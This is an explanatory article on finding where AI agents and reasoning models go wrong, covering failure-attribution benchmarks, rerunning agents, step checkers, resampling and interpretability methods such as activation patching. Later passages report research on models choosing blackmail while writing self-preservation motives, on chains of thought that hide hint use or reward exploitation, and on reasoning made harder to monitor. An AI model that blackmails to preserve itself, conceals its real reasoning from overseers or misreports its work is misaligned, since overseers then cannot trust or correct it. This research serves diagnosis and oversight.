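SOAP still needs some labels. Its developers used labelled steps in a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and the band of patterns. Using all the patterns instead of the chosen band cuts the first stage's accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 39% to 12%. A company that adopted the method would probably still have to label some of its own failures.

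A model's activations can help locate the mistaken step even when its answers are poor. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models, using runs with labelled steps. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found 48% of the mistaken steps in the algorithm-generated runs, while three ways of prompting the model each found at most 14%. *ReCast*, however, reports that activations only weakly distinguish the step that caused the failure, and trains another network to transform them first. These results are compatible, because the classifier only had to rank one step above about eight others and was still wrong more than half the time.

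Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid step labels in another way. Reinforcement learning makes actions that tend to earn rewards more likely, so they compare the probability that a model gives to each action before and after this training:

score = log (probability after training / probability before training)

A low score suggests a bad step. On Who&When, the method was nearly as accurate as one trained specifically for the task. But it requires two versions of the same model, and most developers don't release the earlier one.

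### How accurate the methods are now

Scores on Who&When have risen a lot since 2025. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the exact step where the agent went wrong, combining the algorithm-generated and hand-crafted runs. Direct prompting means giving a language model the run and asking it to name that step. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra this way, and Qi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6.

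| Method | Language model | Was the correct answer to the task supplied? | Runs tested | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | Not among the stated inputs | 184 | 53% |
| Direct prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not among the stated inputs | about 91 | 47% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 92 | 43% |
| Direct prompting | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 184 | 41% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | No | 184 | 40% |

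Supplying the answer doesn't always help. It lowered SOAP's accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 48% to 43%, a difference of about three runs.

The ranking is uncertain because, with so few runs, the difference between DeFA and direct prompting of GPT-5.6 Terra could easily be due to chance. Much of the improvement since 2025 may come from better language models rather than from the methods around them. TRAJDEBUG found 40% of the steps, no more than Claude Opus 4.6 found when prompted directly, although on average across seven sets of runs TRAJDEBUG did better than every directly prompted model.

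Small differences in the set-up also affect the results. When Deng and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4-Pro whole runs and asked for the mistake, it named the exact step in 15% of them. In Qi and colleagues' test, the same model did so in 35%. The 15% rises to 46% if an answer one step away counts as correct, so the model may have been miscounting the steps. Some of DeFA's advantage over simple prompting could therefore come from keeping better track of the step numbers.

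Accuracy falls sharply on long runs, where people most need help finding the error. DeFA found the right step in only 17% of the Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps. Qi and colleagues had people label 86 failed programming runs that averaged 120 steps, and TRAJDEBUG found the right step in 24% of them. The labels were also less reliable for these long runs. At least two of the three annotators agreed on a usable label in 92% of them, compared with 98% of a set of shorter customer-service runs.

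An approximate answer can still save time. On the hand-crafted runs, FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 found the exact step in 26% of cases but came within five steps in 53%. In those cases, a person could find the error by reading eleven steps instead of fifty. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that fuller logs might raise all these scores.

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher. Its 12,326 labelled failures were made by replaying the start of a run exactly and then inserting one error, so the labels are based on actual reruns. On 300 of its text-based runs, DeFA found the right step in 80% and a single prompt to the same model found it in 70%. The runs are shorter, and an inserted error may stand out more than one an agent makes naturally, so these figures probably overstate how well the methods would do on a company's own failures.

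### Rerunning the agent from each step

The most direct way to find where a run went wrong is to restart it from different points and see how often it succeeds. Suppose the shop has a second agent, which must email the manager the number of coats customers returned in September. It filters the records by date of purchase instead of date of return and sends the wrong number. The investigator keeps the first step of the run, lets the agent redo the rest 20 times, and counts the successes. She then does the same with the first two steps kept, and so on.

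| Last recorded step kept | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| 1. Opens the returns database | 15 |
| 2. Selects coats | 14 |
| 3. Filters by date of purchase | 4 |
| 4. Counts the rows | 3 |
| 5. Emails the number to the manager | 0 |
| 6. Closes the task | 0 |

The damage done by each step is the fall in the success rate when the investigator keeps it:

damage(t) = (success rate with steps 1 to t − 1 kept) − (success rate with steps 1 to t kept)

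For step 3, the fall in success rate is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, by far the largest. The 95% confidence interval is about 48–85% for 14 successes out of 20 reruns and 8–42% for 4 out of 20. The intervals don't overlap, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Yet the agent could still succeed after step 3, because in a few reruns it noticed the wrong filter and corrected it. After step 5, when the email had been sent, it succeeded in 0 of 20 reruns. That result alone is weak evidence that step 5 made the failure final, since it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. But the investigator also knows that nobody can unsend the email.

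Both steps are useful to identify, because step 3 is the mistake to correct and step 5 is the last point at which a check could have stopped it. Published benchmarks differ in which one they label. Who&When defines the error step as the earliest decisive error, which would be step 3. Chen and colleagues labelled the step at which failure became inevitable, which would be step 5. A method could be marked wrong on one benchmark for an answer that the other would accept.

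This procedure differs slightly from the formal definition. Redoing step 3 replaces it with whatever the agent does next time, which may also be wrong. To test the mistake itself, the investigator would write in the correct filter and rerun the agent from there. The agent could still make mistakes in later steps.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In a 60-step run, a replay from step 1 takes about 60 steps, a replay from step 2 takes about 59, and so on, so one replay from every step takes about 1,830 steps in total. Twenty replays from each step take about 36,600, or 610 times the length of the original run. If the success rate falls mainly in one place, the investigator can start from the middle and repeatedly halve the search range, which takes only about six restart points instead of 60. This shortcut may miss the most damaging step if the success rate falls gradually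 or in several places.

Oh and colleagues note that in many real settings an agent can't be rerun repeatedly, because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be undone. Here the shop would need a test copy of its email system too, and the copy would have to behave like the original.

A copy restored from a saved state can appear exact and still behave differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each one with a fixed set of actions and no language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed.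 Once they saved that too, all 24 matched the original. The divergences never changed the final grade in this test, so their practical importance is uncertain. But comparing copies only with each other would have missed them, so an investigator should check an unchanged replay against the original run.

A reasonable compromise is to use one of the methods that need less computation to suggest a few steps, then rerun only from those. If it suggests steps 12, 16 and 19 of a 60-step run, 20 corrected and 20 unchanged reruns from each would take 5,320 steps, about a seventh as many as rerunning from every step. The reruns can rule out a step that was wrongly suggested, but they can't find the faulty step if it wasn't suggested. DeFA's list of candidates, for example, omitted the labelled step in 17% of the runs in Who&When.

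## Finding the error in a model's written reasoning

Once investigators know which step of a run went wrong, they can look for the mistake in the chain of thought behind it. Suppose the shop's agent wrote these sentences before it paid:

1. The coat arrived 46 days ago.
2. Her account is active, so she is a loyalty member.
3. Members have 60 days to return an item.
4. She is within the limit, so a refund is due.

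Sentence 1 is wrong, because the coat arrived 45 days ago, but that error made no difference. Sentence 2 is also wrong, and it led to the payment, so a search that stopped at the first wrong sentence would miss the cause. Checking each sentence against the facts and the sentences before it shows which ones are wrong, but it takes an experiment to find out which one affected the answer.

### Scoring each step

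The usual tool for finding a wrong sentence is a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step of a solution. (Developers also use the scores as rewards in training, hence the name.) *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out a difficulty in defining the task. After the first mistake, later steps may follow logically from a false result, so it is unclear whether to call them right or wrong. The paper avoids this by labelling everything written so far instead of the single step:

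y(t) = 1 if steps 1 to t contain an error, and 0 if they don't

Once y(t) reaches 1, it stays there. The model estimates y(t) after every step, and its answer is the first step at which the estimate crosses a chosen threshold. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) notes that in training, an answer slightly too late is worse than one slightly too early, because a late answer causes wrong steps to be rewarded. A late answer is probably also worse for an investigator, who will reach the mistake by reading on from an early answer but may miss it when starting from a late one.

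Many of these models use PRM800K, a 2023 data set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the individual steps. Such labels are expensive, so other developers estimate them by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. Sentence 1 of the refund reasoning would score well because the extra day doesn't change the answer.

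ProcessBench, from 2024, became the standard test. A model receives a mathematics problem and a step-by-step solution, and has to name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names the exact step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes, then

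F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that passes everything has b = 1 but a = 0, so it scores 0. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a step scorer trained on counted continuations averaged only 27.7 out of 100 on this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise concludes that labelled steps remain particularly important for finding the first error.

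### How accurate the checkers are now

ProcessBench has become too easy to be much of a test for current systems, since its solutions come from weak and mid-level models. Pandit and colleagues instead used 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the steps. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 olympiad proofs in algebra and number theory. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports recent ProcessBench results.

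| Test | Checker | Type of checker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | o1-mini | General model, prompted | 87.9 (F1) |
| ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step scorer | 78.3 (F1) |
| ProcessBench | GPRM-14B | Step scorer | 75.8 (F1) |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | General model, prompted | 69.7 (F1) |
| Hard2Verify | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step scorer | 37.3 (F1) |
| Olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 | General model, prompted | 72.3% exactly right |
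| Olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 with formal checking | Combined system | 81.4% exactly right |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others because they use plain accuracy, which credits a checker for naming the right step in a faulty proof and for passing a correct one. On ProcessBench, a prompted general model from 2024 beats the specialised scorers. The 72B scorer's score falls by more than half when the solutions come from stronger models. Pandit and colleagues say weaker checkers score low because they mark nearly every step correct.

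It is easier to tell that a proof is faulty than to find the fault. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on the Hard2Verify benchmark when it only had to separate faulty solutions from correct ones, about 20 points more than when it had to find the first error. It is also easier to score well when every wrong step counts than when only the first does. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but the benchmark counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, so a checker can miss the first wrong step and still find most of the rest.

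FaithSieve does its formal checking in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. The system breaks the written proof into small inferences, picks out the suspicious ones and translates each into a Lean statement. Translation is the weak point, because a model may drop an assumption or reverse an implication and then prove something the author never claimed. So another model compares each translation with the original, and the system gives the Lean result weight only if the two match. The inferences have to be small because, if a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a direct proof that a implies c would hide a mistake in either step. This approach suits mathematics, but the shop's confusion over membership would be hard to state as a theorem.

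A model that writes proofs well may still check them poorly. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. It also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. It missed many reasoning errors of kinds it seldom made in its own proofs.

### Long reasoning with detours

Unlike a finished proof, a chain of thought may include ideas that the model tries and then rejects. A rejected idea isn't the error, but a scorer given only the text up to that point can mistake it for one. Zhang and colleagues found that without the later steps, a checker placed the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and in the wrong place in 37.6%. With the later steps, wrong placements fell to 15.7%. An investigator always has the later steps and has no reason to withhold them from the checker. Zhang and colleagues' 14B model, trained on mathematics, also found the earliest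 error in 54% of a set of failed agent runs, compared with 28% for a directly prompted GPT-4.1.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks what a model has established at each point in its reasoning. The paper studies Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks. A language model converts each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, assuming a case or rejecting one, and ordinary code adds the operation to a tree. The code can then check whether a new result follows from the earlier results on its branch. In one puzzle, the model assumed a case at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. A process reward model missed the contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where the model correctly abandoned the case.

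Four annotators reviewed the steps that each method flagged as unsupported deductions. They confirmed 78% of the steps flagged by ARBOR and 9% of those flagged by the process reward model. ARBOR found 80% of the confirmed steps, and the process reward model found 9%. The last two percentages may be too high, because the annotators reviewed only steps that some method had flagged. ARBOR also requires a task with exact rules, so that code can compute which statements follow from which. Most office work isn't simple enough for this, though a refund policy might be.

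ARBOR's results also suggest that contradictions deserve more attention than repetition. When the model committed to an answer that its own results contradicted, the odds of the run ending wrong were about ten times those of other runs of the same length on the same task. Repeating a result it had already derived added some unnecessary text but did little harm to the answer.

### Comparing failed and successful attempts

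*HPFA*, from August 2026, finds the mistake by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one by the same model:

1. It runs the model on a problem up to eight times, until it has one attempt of each kind.
2. A language model splits both attempts into small operations, matches the ones they share, and records which earlier results each operation uses. An operation may need several results together, so each link can join a whole group of steps. Mathematicians call such a structure a hypergraph.
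3. HPFA walks back from the correct answer to an operation that both attempts contain. The steps after it in the failed attempt that have no match in the successful one become suspects.
4. It replaces a suspect with a repaired version and has the model write the rest again. If the answer is now right, that suspect is the root cause. If no repair works, HPFA moves further back and repeats the search.

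With Qwen3-8B, this led to a working repair in 65% of failed attempts at the competition problems in MATH500 and 53% of failed attempts at a set of coding problems. The better of two rival methods repaired 31% and 17%. On school-level problems with about eight steps, the links made the results slightly worse, presumably because there were already few steps that could contain the error.

*HPFA* defines the root cause much like the decisive error, as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a correct answer, but its formula doesn't require that step to be a mistake. This rule selects early steps too readily, because the model rewrites everything after the replacement and may do better the second time. HPFA works only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Suppose it solves one in four attempts, and the real mistake in a failed attempt is at step 9. Rewording a sound step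 1 and continuing would still succeed about a quarter of the time. In five tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and any success would lead the rule to select step 1 as the root cause.

The search procedure partly avoids this by starting near the answer and stopping at the first repair that works. But then it may not return the earliest repairable step, which is what the definition calls for. A better rule would be to choose the earliest step whose correction raises the success rate well above the rate with the original step left in. The published scores have the same weakness, since they count a repair as a success when the new answer is right, and some of those answers would have been right by luck.

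HPFA can also help when the fault lies in the input. In 108 test cases, the model answered a question incorrectly after software had replaced private details with placeholders. The redaction caused some of these errors, for example when the software gave one person two different placeholders and the model took them for two people. Correcting the model's reasoning wouldn't help in those cases, which matters to anyone who investigates from redacted logs.

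A model trained on HPFA's findings can identify a mistake without comparing the failed attempt with a successful one. Qwen3-8B used these diagnoses to revise its answers to 500 mathematics problems, and it corrected 69 wrong answers but made 42 right answers wrong.

### Which sentence moved the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's influence by resampling. They cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and have the model continue to an answer 100 times. They do the same with the sentence left in, then compare the two sets of answers. This is replay applied to single sentences instead of whole agent runs. The model may immediately restate the removed sentence in different words, so from the runs without it, they count only those that begin with a sentence of different meaning.

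If P(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it, the measure is

importance = the sum, over all answers, of P(a) × ln (P(a) / Q(a))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when removing the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the agent pays in 90 of 100 continuations with sentence 2 and in 20 of 100 without it. The importance of sentence 2 is 0.2 × ln (0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln (0.8/0.1), or 1.36. If removing sentence 1 only lowers the number of payments from 90 to 88, its importance is 0.002.

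Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 chains of thought from a model with 14 billion weights, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea mattered more than those that recalled facts or calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, ranks calculations highest. The rankings differ because a calculation may determine the answer even though it is almost inevitable once the plan is set.

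One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. But the first 6 needs only three bits (110), so the correct answer is 19. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal first. Sentence 13 contains no result, so checking whether each statement is true would not reveal its importance.

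The method takes a lot of computation. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence of an average chain would take roughly 30 million tokens. The sample is also small. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, like other counterfactual tests, doesn't fully handle answers with several sufficient causes.

### Stated reasons that return or don't matter

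In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address the related problem that a model may restate a removed idea several sentences later. They remove the idea again each time it returns and count how many removals it takes to keep it out. They then measure its importance using only continuations in which it never reappears.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. Before choosing blackmail, four models had written sentences that suggested self-preservation as a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had more effect. This is good evidence that stating the motive didn't drive the decision, though something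 like the motive could still have influenced the decision from within the network without appearing in the text.

Macar and colleagues also found a problem with testing a sentence by replacing it with a handwritten one. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero, as did sentences borrowed from other chains of thought. Models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit what they had been writing. When the researchers generated many continuations and picked one in which the model itself expressed the same doubt, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. To test sentence 2, the shop should therefore sample the agent until it writes something like "an active account doesn't prove membership", and continue from there, because a handwritten correction could fail to stop the refund even if sentence 2 caused it.

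### Whether the text gives the real cause

All these methods start from the model's written reasoning, which may not contain the cause of the error. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a stated opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning had taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

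Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Scoring affects the rates too, as Young had earlier found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A single rate for how honest reasoning text is would therefore mean little, although *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models.

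An investigator should also read the reasoning, not just the reply to the user. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

A hint can influence a model's written reasoning even when the text never mentions it. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, and copied longer and longer portions into a prompt that had no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible. Models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when given a hint. In a case like this, a step scorer may find nothing clearly false and resampling may find no decisive sentence, so the investigator has to change the prompt to find the cause.

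A common objection to the hint experiments is that their questions don't require much written reasoning. A model may be able to pick one of four answers without reasoning in text, so what it writes can be little more than a justification. In a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so an error in the text is much more likely to be the one that produced the answer. Young cites earlier experiments that support this. Researchers cut short or corrupted Claude models' reasoning and found that how much the answer depended on it varied substantially between tasks. But people may not be able to follow the reasoning even when the model needs it. Young also cites work showing that models can encode reasoning in words that hide it from a human reader. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

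The refund decision is more like the multiple-choice questions than the long calculation, because the agent could have decided to pay without writing anything. Sentence 2 is a good lead, but rewording the customer's record and rerunning the agent gives stronger evidence. With access to the weights, an investigator could also compare the sentence with the network's activations.

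## Finding the error inside the network

The shop's agent wrote that the customer's account was active and that she was therefore a member, but the network may have arrived at the refund another way. An investigator who has the weights can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. The shop could do this only if the model's developer has released the weights.

A typical language model has dozens of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. Within a layer, several attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and each head can copy from different places. The rest of the layer is a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into scores for the next token. The agent's mistake could come from any of these parts, or from many together.

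### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching is a counterfactual test on part of a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which the shop could follow like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt contains the line "login: enabled", and the model correctly concludes that the customer isn't a member. The corrupted prompt contains "account: active" instead, and the model gets it wrong. The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
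2. End both prompts just before the model answers whether she is a member. The measure is the score gap, which is the score for "no" minus the score for "yes".
3. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
4. Run the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same place. The later layers then compute with the copied value.
5. Measure the gap again, and repeat the test for other layers and positions.

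Suppose the gap is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. When the investigator copies what layer 12 has computed at the word "active", the gap becomes 2.0.

share restored = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

= (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

The copied activation restores 75% of the gap, so it carries most of the wording's effect. If copying another activation raised the gap only to −0.9, it would restore 2.5%, and the investigator could probably ignore that part of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as everything a layer has computed for one token, before testing single heads and neurons.

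The result shows only which parts of the network handle the difference between the two prompts. Both versions of the shop's prompt contain the same refund policy, so the parts that process the policy won't show up, even though the decision depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from a sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language.

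The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is enough to restore the right answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original activation is necessary. Suppose the model gives the right answer, "no", only when two heads both pass on the right signal. Restoring one head in the corrupted run doesn't fix the answer, because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either head in the clean run breaks it. If one working head is enough, restoring either head fixes the answer and corrupting only one doesn't break it. This happens in real networks that have backup components.

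### Choosing what to measure

The 75% figure depends on measuring the gap in scores. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, the three gaps would correspond to a 95%, 27% and 88% chance of "no", so the same patch would restore about 90% of the difference in probability. The score gap is usually the better guide because the parts of a network add their contributions to the scores, and the same addition can change a probability by a little or a lot depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important in GPT-2 XL when they measured probability than when they measured the score gap.

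The score gap can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the network may push all the scores closer together and raise the gap from −1.0 to 0. That is a 25% restoration by the formula, although the model is no closer to working out the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores as well.

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. They created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the numbers representing the clean prompt's tokens. Few researchers use this version now, because the model can still answer correctly if the noise is slightly too weak, and because noise can't isolate one detail as a reworded prompt can.

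### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Each exact test requires another run of the model, and there may be many activations to test. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how a small change in each number would affect the result.

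estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the score gap changes for a small change in the activation. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the clean run, and the slope is 0.3, the estimated change in the score gap is (2.5 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.6. This estimate is right only if the slope stays the same between the two activations, and in a real network it often doesn't.

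Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can miss important components in two situations. The first involves an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word. A small change barely affects the head, so its slope is close to zero, but a large change may switch its attention to another word. The second involves a component that affects the answer by two routes that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the effect through later layers is −0.8, the true total is 0.2. If the estimate puts the second effect at −1.0, the total is zero and the component is left off the list.

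Their improved method recalculates the attention step exactly and estimates only the rest. It also repeats the estimate while blocking one layer's contribution at a time, which disrupts the cancellation. An investigator can then rank the components by their estimates and patch the top ones exactly. Exact patching removes false alarms but can't recover a component that ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a limit on what they may have missed.

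Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Those layers don't respond in a straight line, so they add a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

corrected effect = (change × slope) + ½ × change² × curvature

If the curvature in the example is −0.2, the correction is −0.4 and the effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The larger the correction is relative to the first estimate, here 0.4 / 0.6 or 0.67, the less reliable that estimate may be. If the ratio is near 1, the estimate could even have the wrong sign. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, a version that makes the change in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself and almost unrelated to it, which is a good reason to doubt corrections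 based only on the component.

Exact measurements can also correct estimates for components that nobody has measured. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many estimates are wrong in the same direction. They patch a small, representative sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the remaining estimates. They use the rest of their 256 exact patches per layer on the components with the largest estimated effects. This cut the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

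The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest components instead nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks in Gemma. Corrections learned from earlier prompts are also risky. They reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% when models completed factual statements, but raised it by 52% when one model had to choose the right name in a sentence.

The sampling method may help only a little in finding the main cause of a single error, since in Gemma both ways of using the time found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The tests also used short sentences with one right answer, which are much simpler than a refund conversation.

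### From components to concepts

Patching might lead the shop to a neuron in layer 12 without showing what the neuron represents. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many neurons.

Researchers can separate the concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People, or another model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These labels are interpretations and can be wrong. While studying how models add numbers, Anthropic's researchers at first thought one feature marked sums ending in 5, but it was actually a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

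Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use features to draw a map of how a model reached one particular output. They call it an attribution graph, and produce it in several stages:

1. They train a large set of features to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features.
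2. They build a replacement model for the prompt in question, with these features in place of the neurons. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, they add the difference back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one.
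4. They remove the features and links that matter least to the output. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explanation.
5. They group features with similar meanings, form a hypothesis, and test it by changing those features in the original model.

The links in the third stage come from a simple product:

link strength = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

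A feature with an activation of 2.0 and a connecting weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8 to the later feature. These contributions can be added together because the method freezes the parts of the network that would make the sum more complicated.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to features that promote the word "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

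### Following one invented answer

The same researchers traced a familiar kind of error. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. They wanted to find out why the model had given a wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

They began with simpler questions. When asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model apologised and didn't answer. Its "can't answer" features appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball", because features for familiar names and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random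 sport.

The question about Karpathy activated several of the known-answer features, though less strongly than the question about Jordan did. These features weakened the default refusal, and the model produced a plausible title. When the researchers suppressed the features enough, the model refused to answer. They also tried the question with Josh Batson, the Anthropic researcher whose interview appears earlier. The model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper of his, but when they activated the known-answer features, it invented one.

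This is much better evidence than a label on a feature, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the behaviour changed with it. The fault was that a familiar name had the same effect as a known answer, much as an active account had the same effect as a membership in the refund error. But suppressing the known-answer features wouldn't be a good general remedy, because in the Jordan question this sometimes made the model express doubt about an answer it otherwise gave correctly.

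The account is also incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Something else in the network must contribute to the decision.

Attribution graphs can also show when written reasoning doesn't match the computation. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph suggested it was guessing. In another run, a user suggested an answer, and the model chose reasoning steps that led to it. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model calculating the square root of 64, consistent with its written reasoning.

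### How often the graphs give an answer

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the explanation covers only a small part of what the model did. A company that used the method on a single incident might find nothing useful.

Part of the reason is that the replacement model is only an approximation. Without the error nodes and fixed attention, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average error in imitating the neurons' outputs was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the error nodes, which nobody can interpret, account for more of those outputs in the larger model. In one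 disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was the right year. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that seem to mark the correct option. The same could easily happen with the refund. If an attention head copied from the account line when it should have looked for a membership, the graph would link "active" to "yes" without showing why the head copied from that line.

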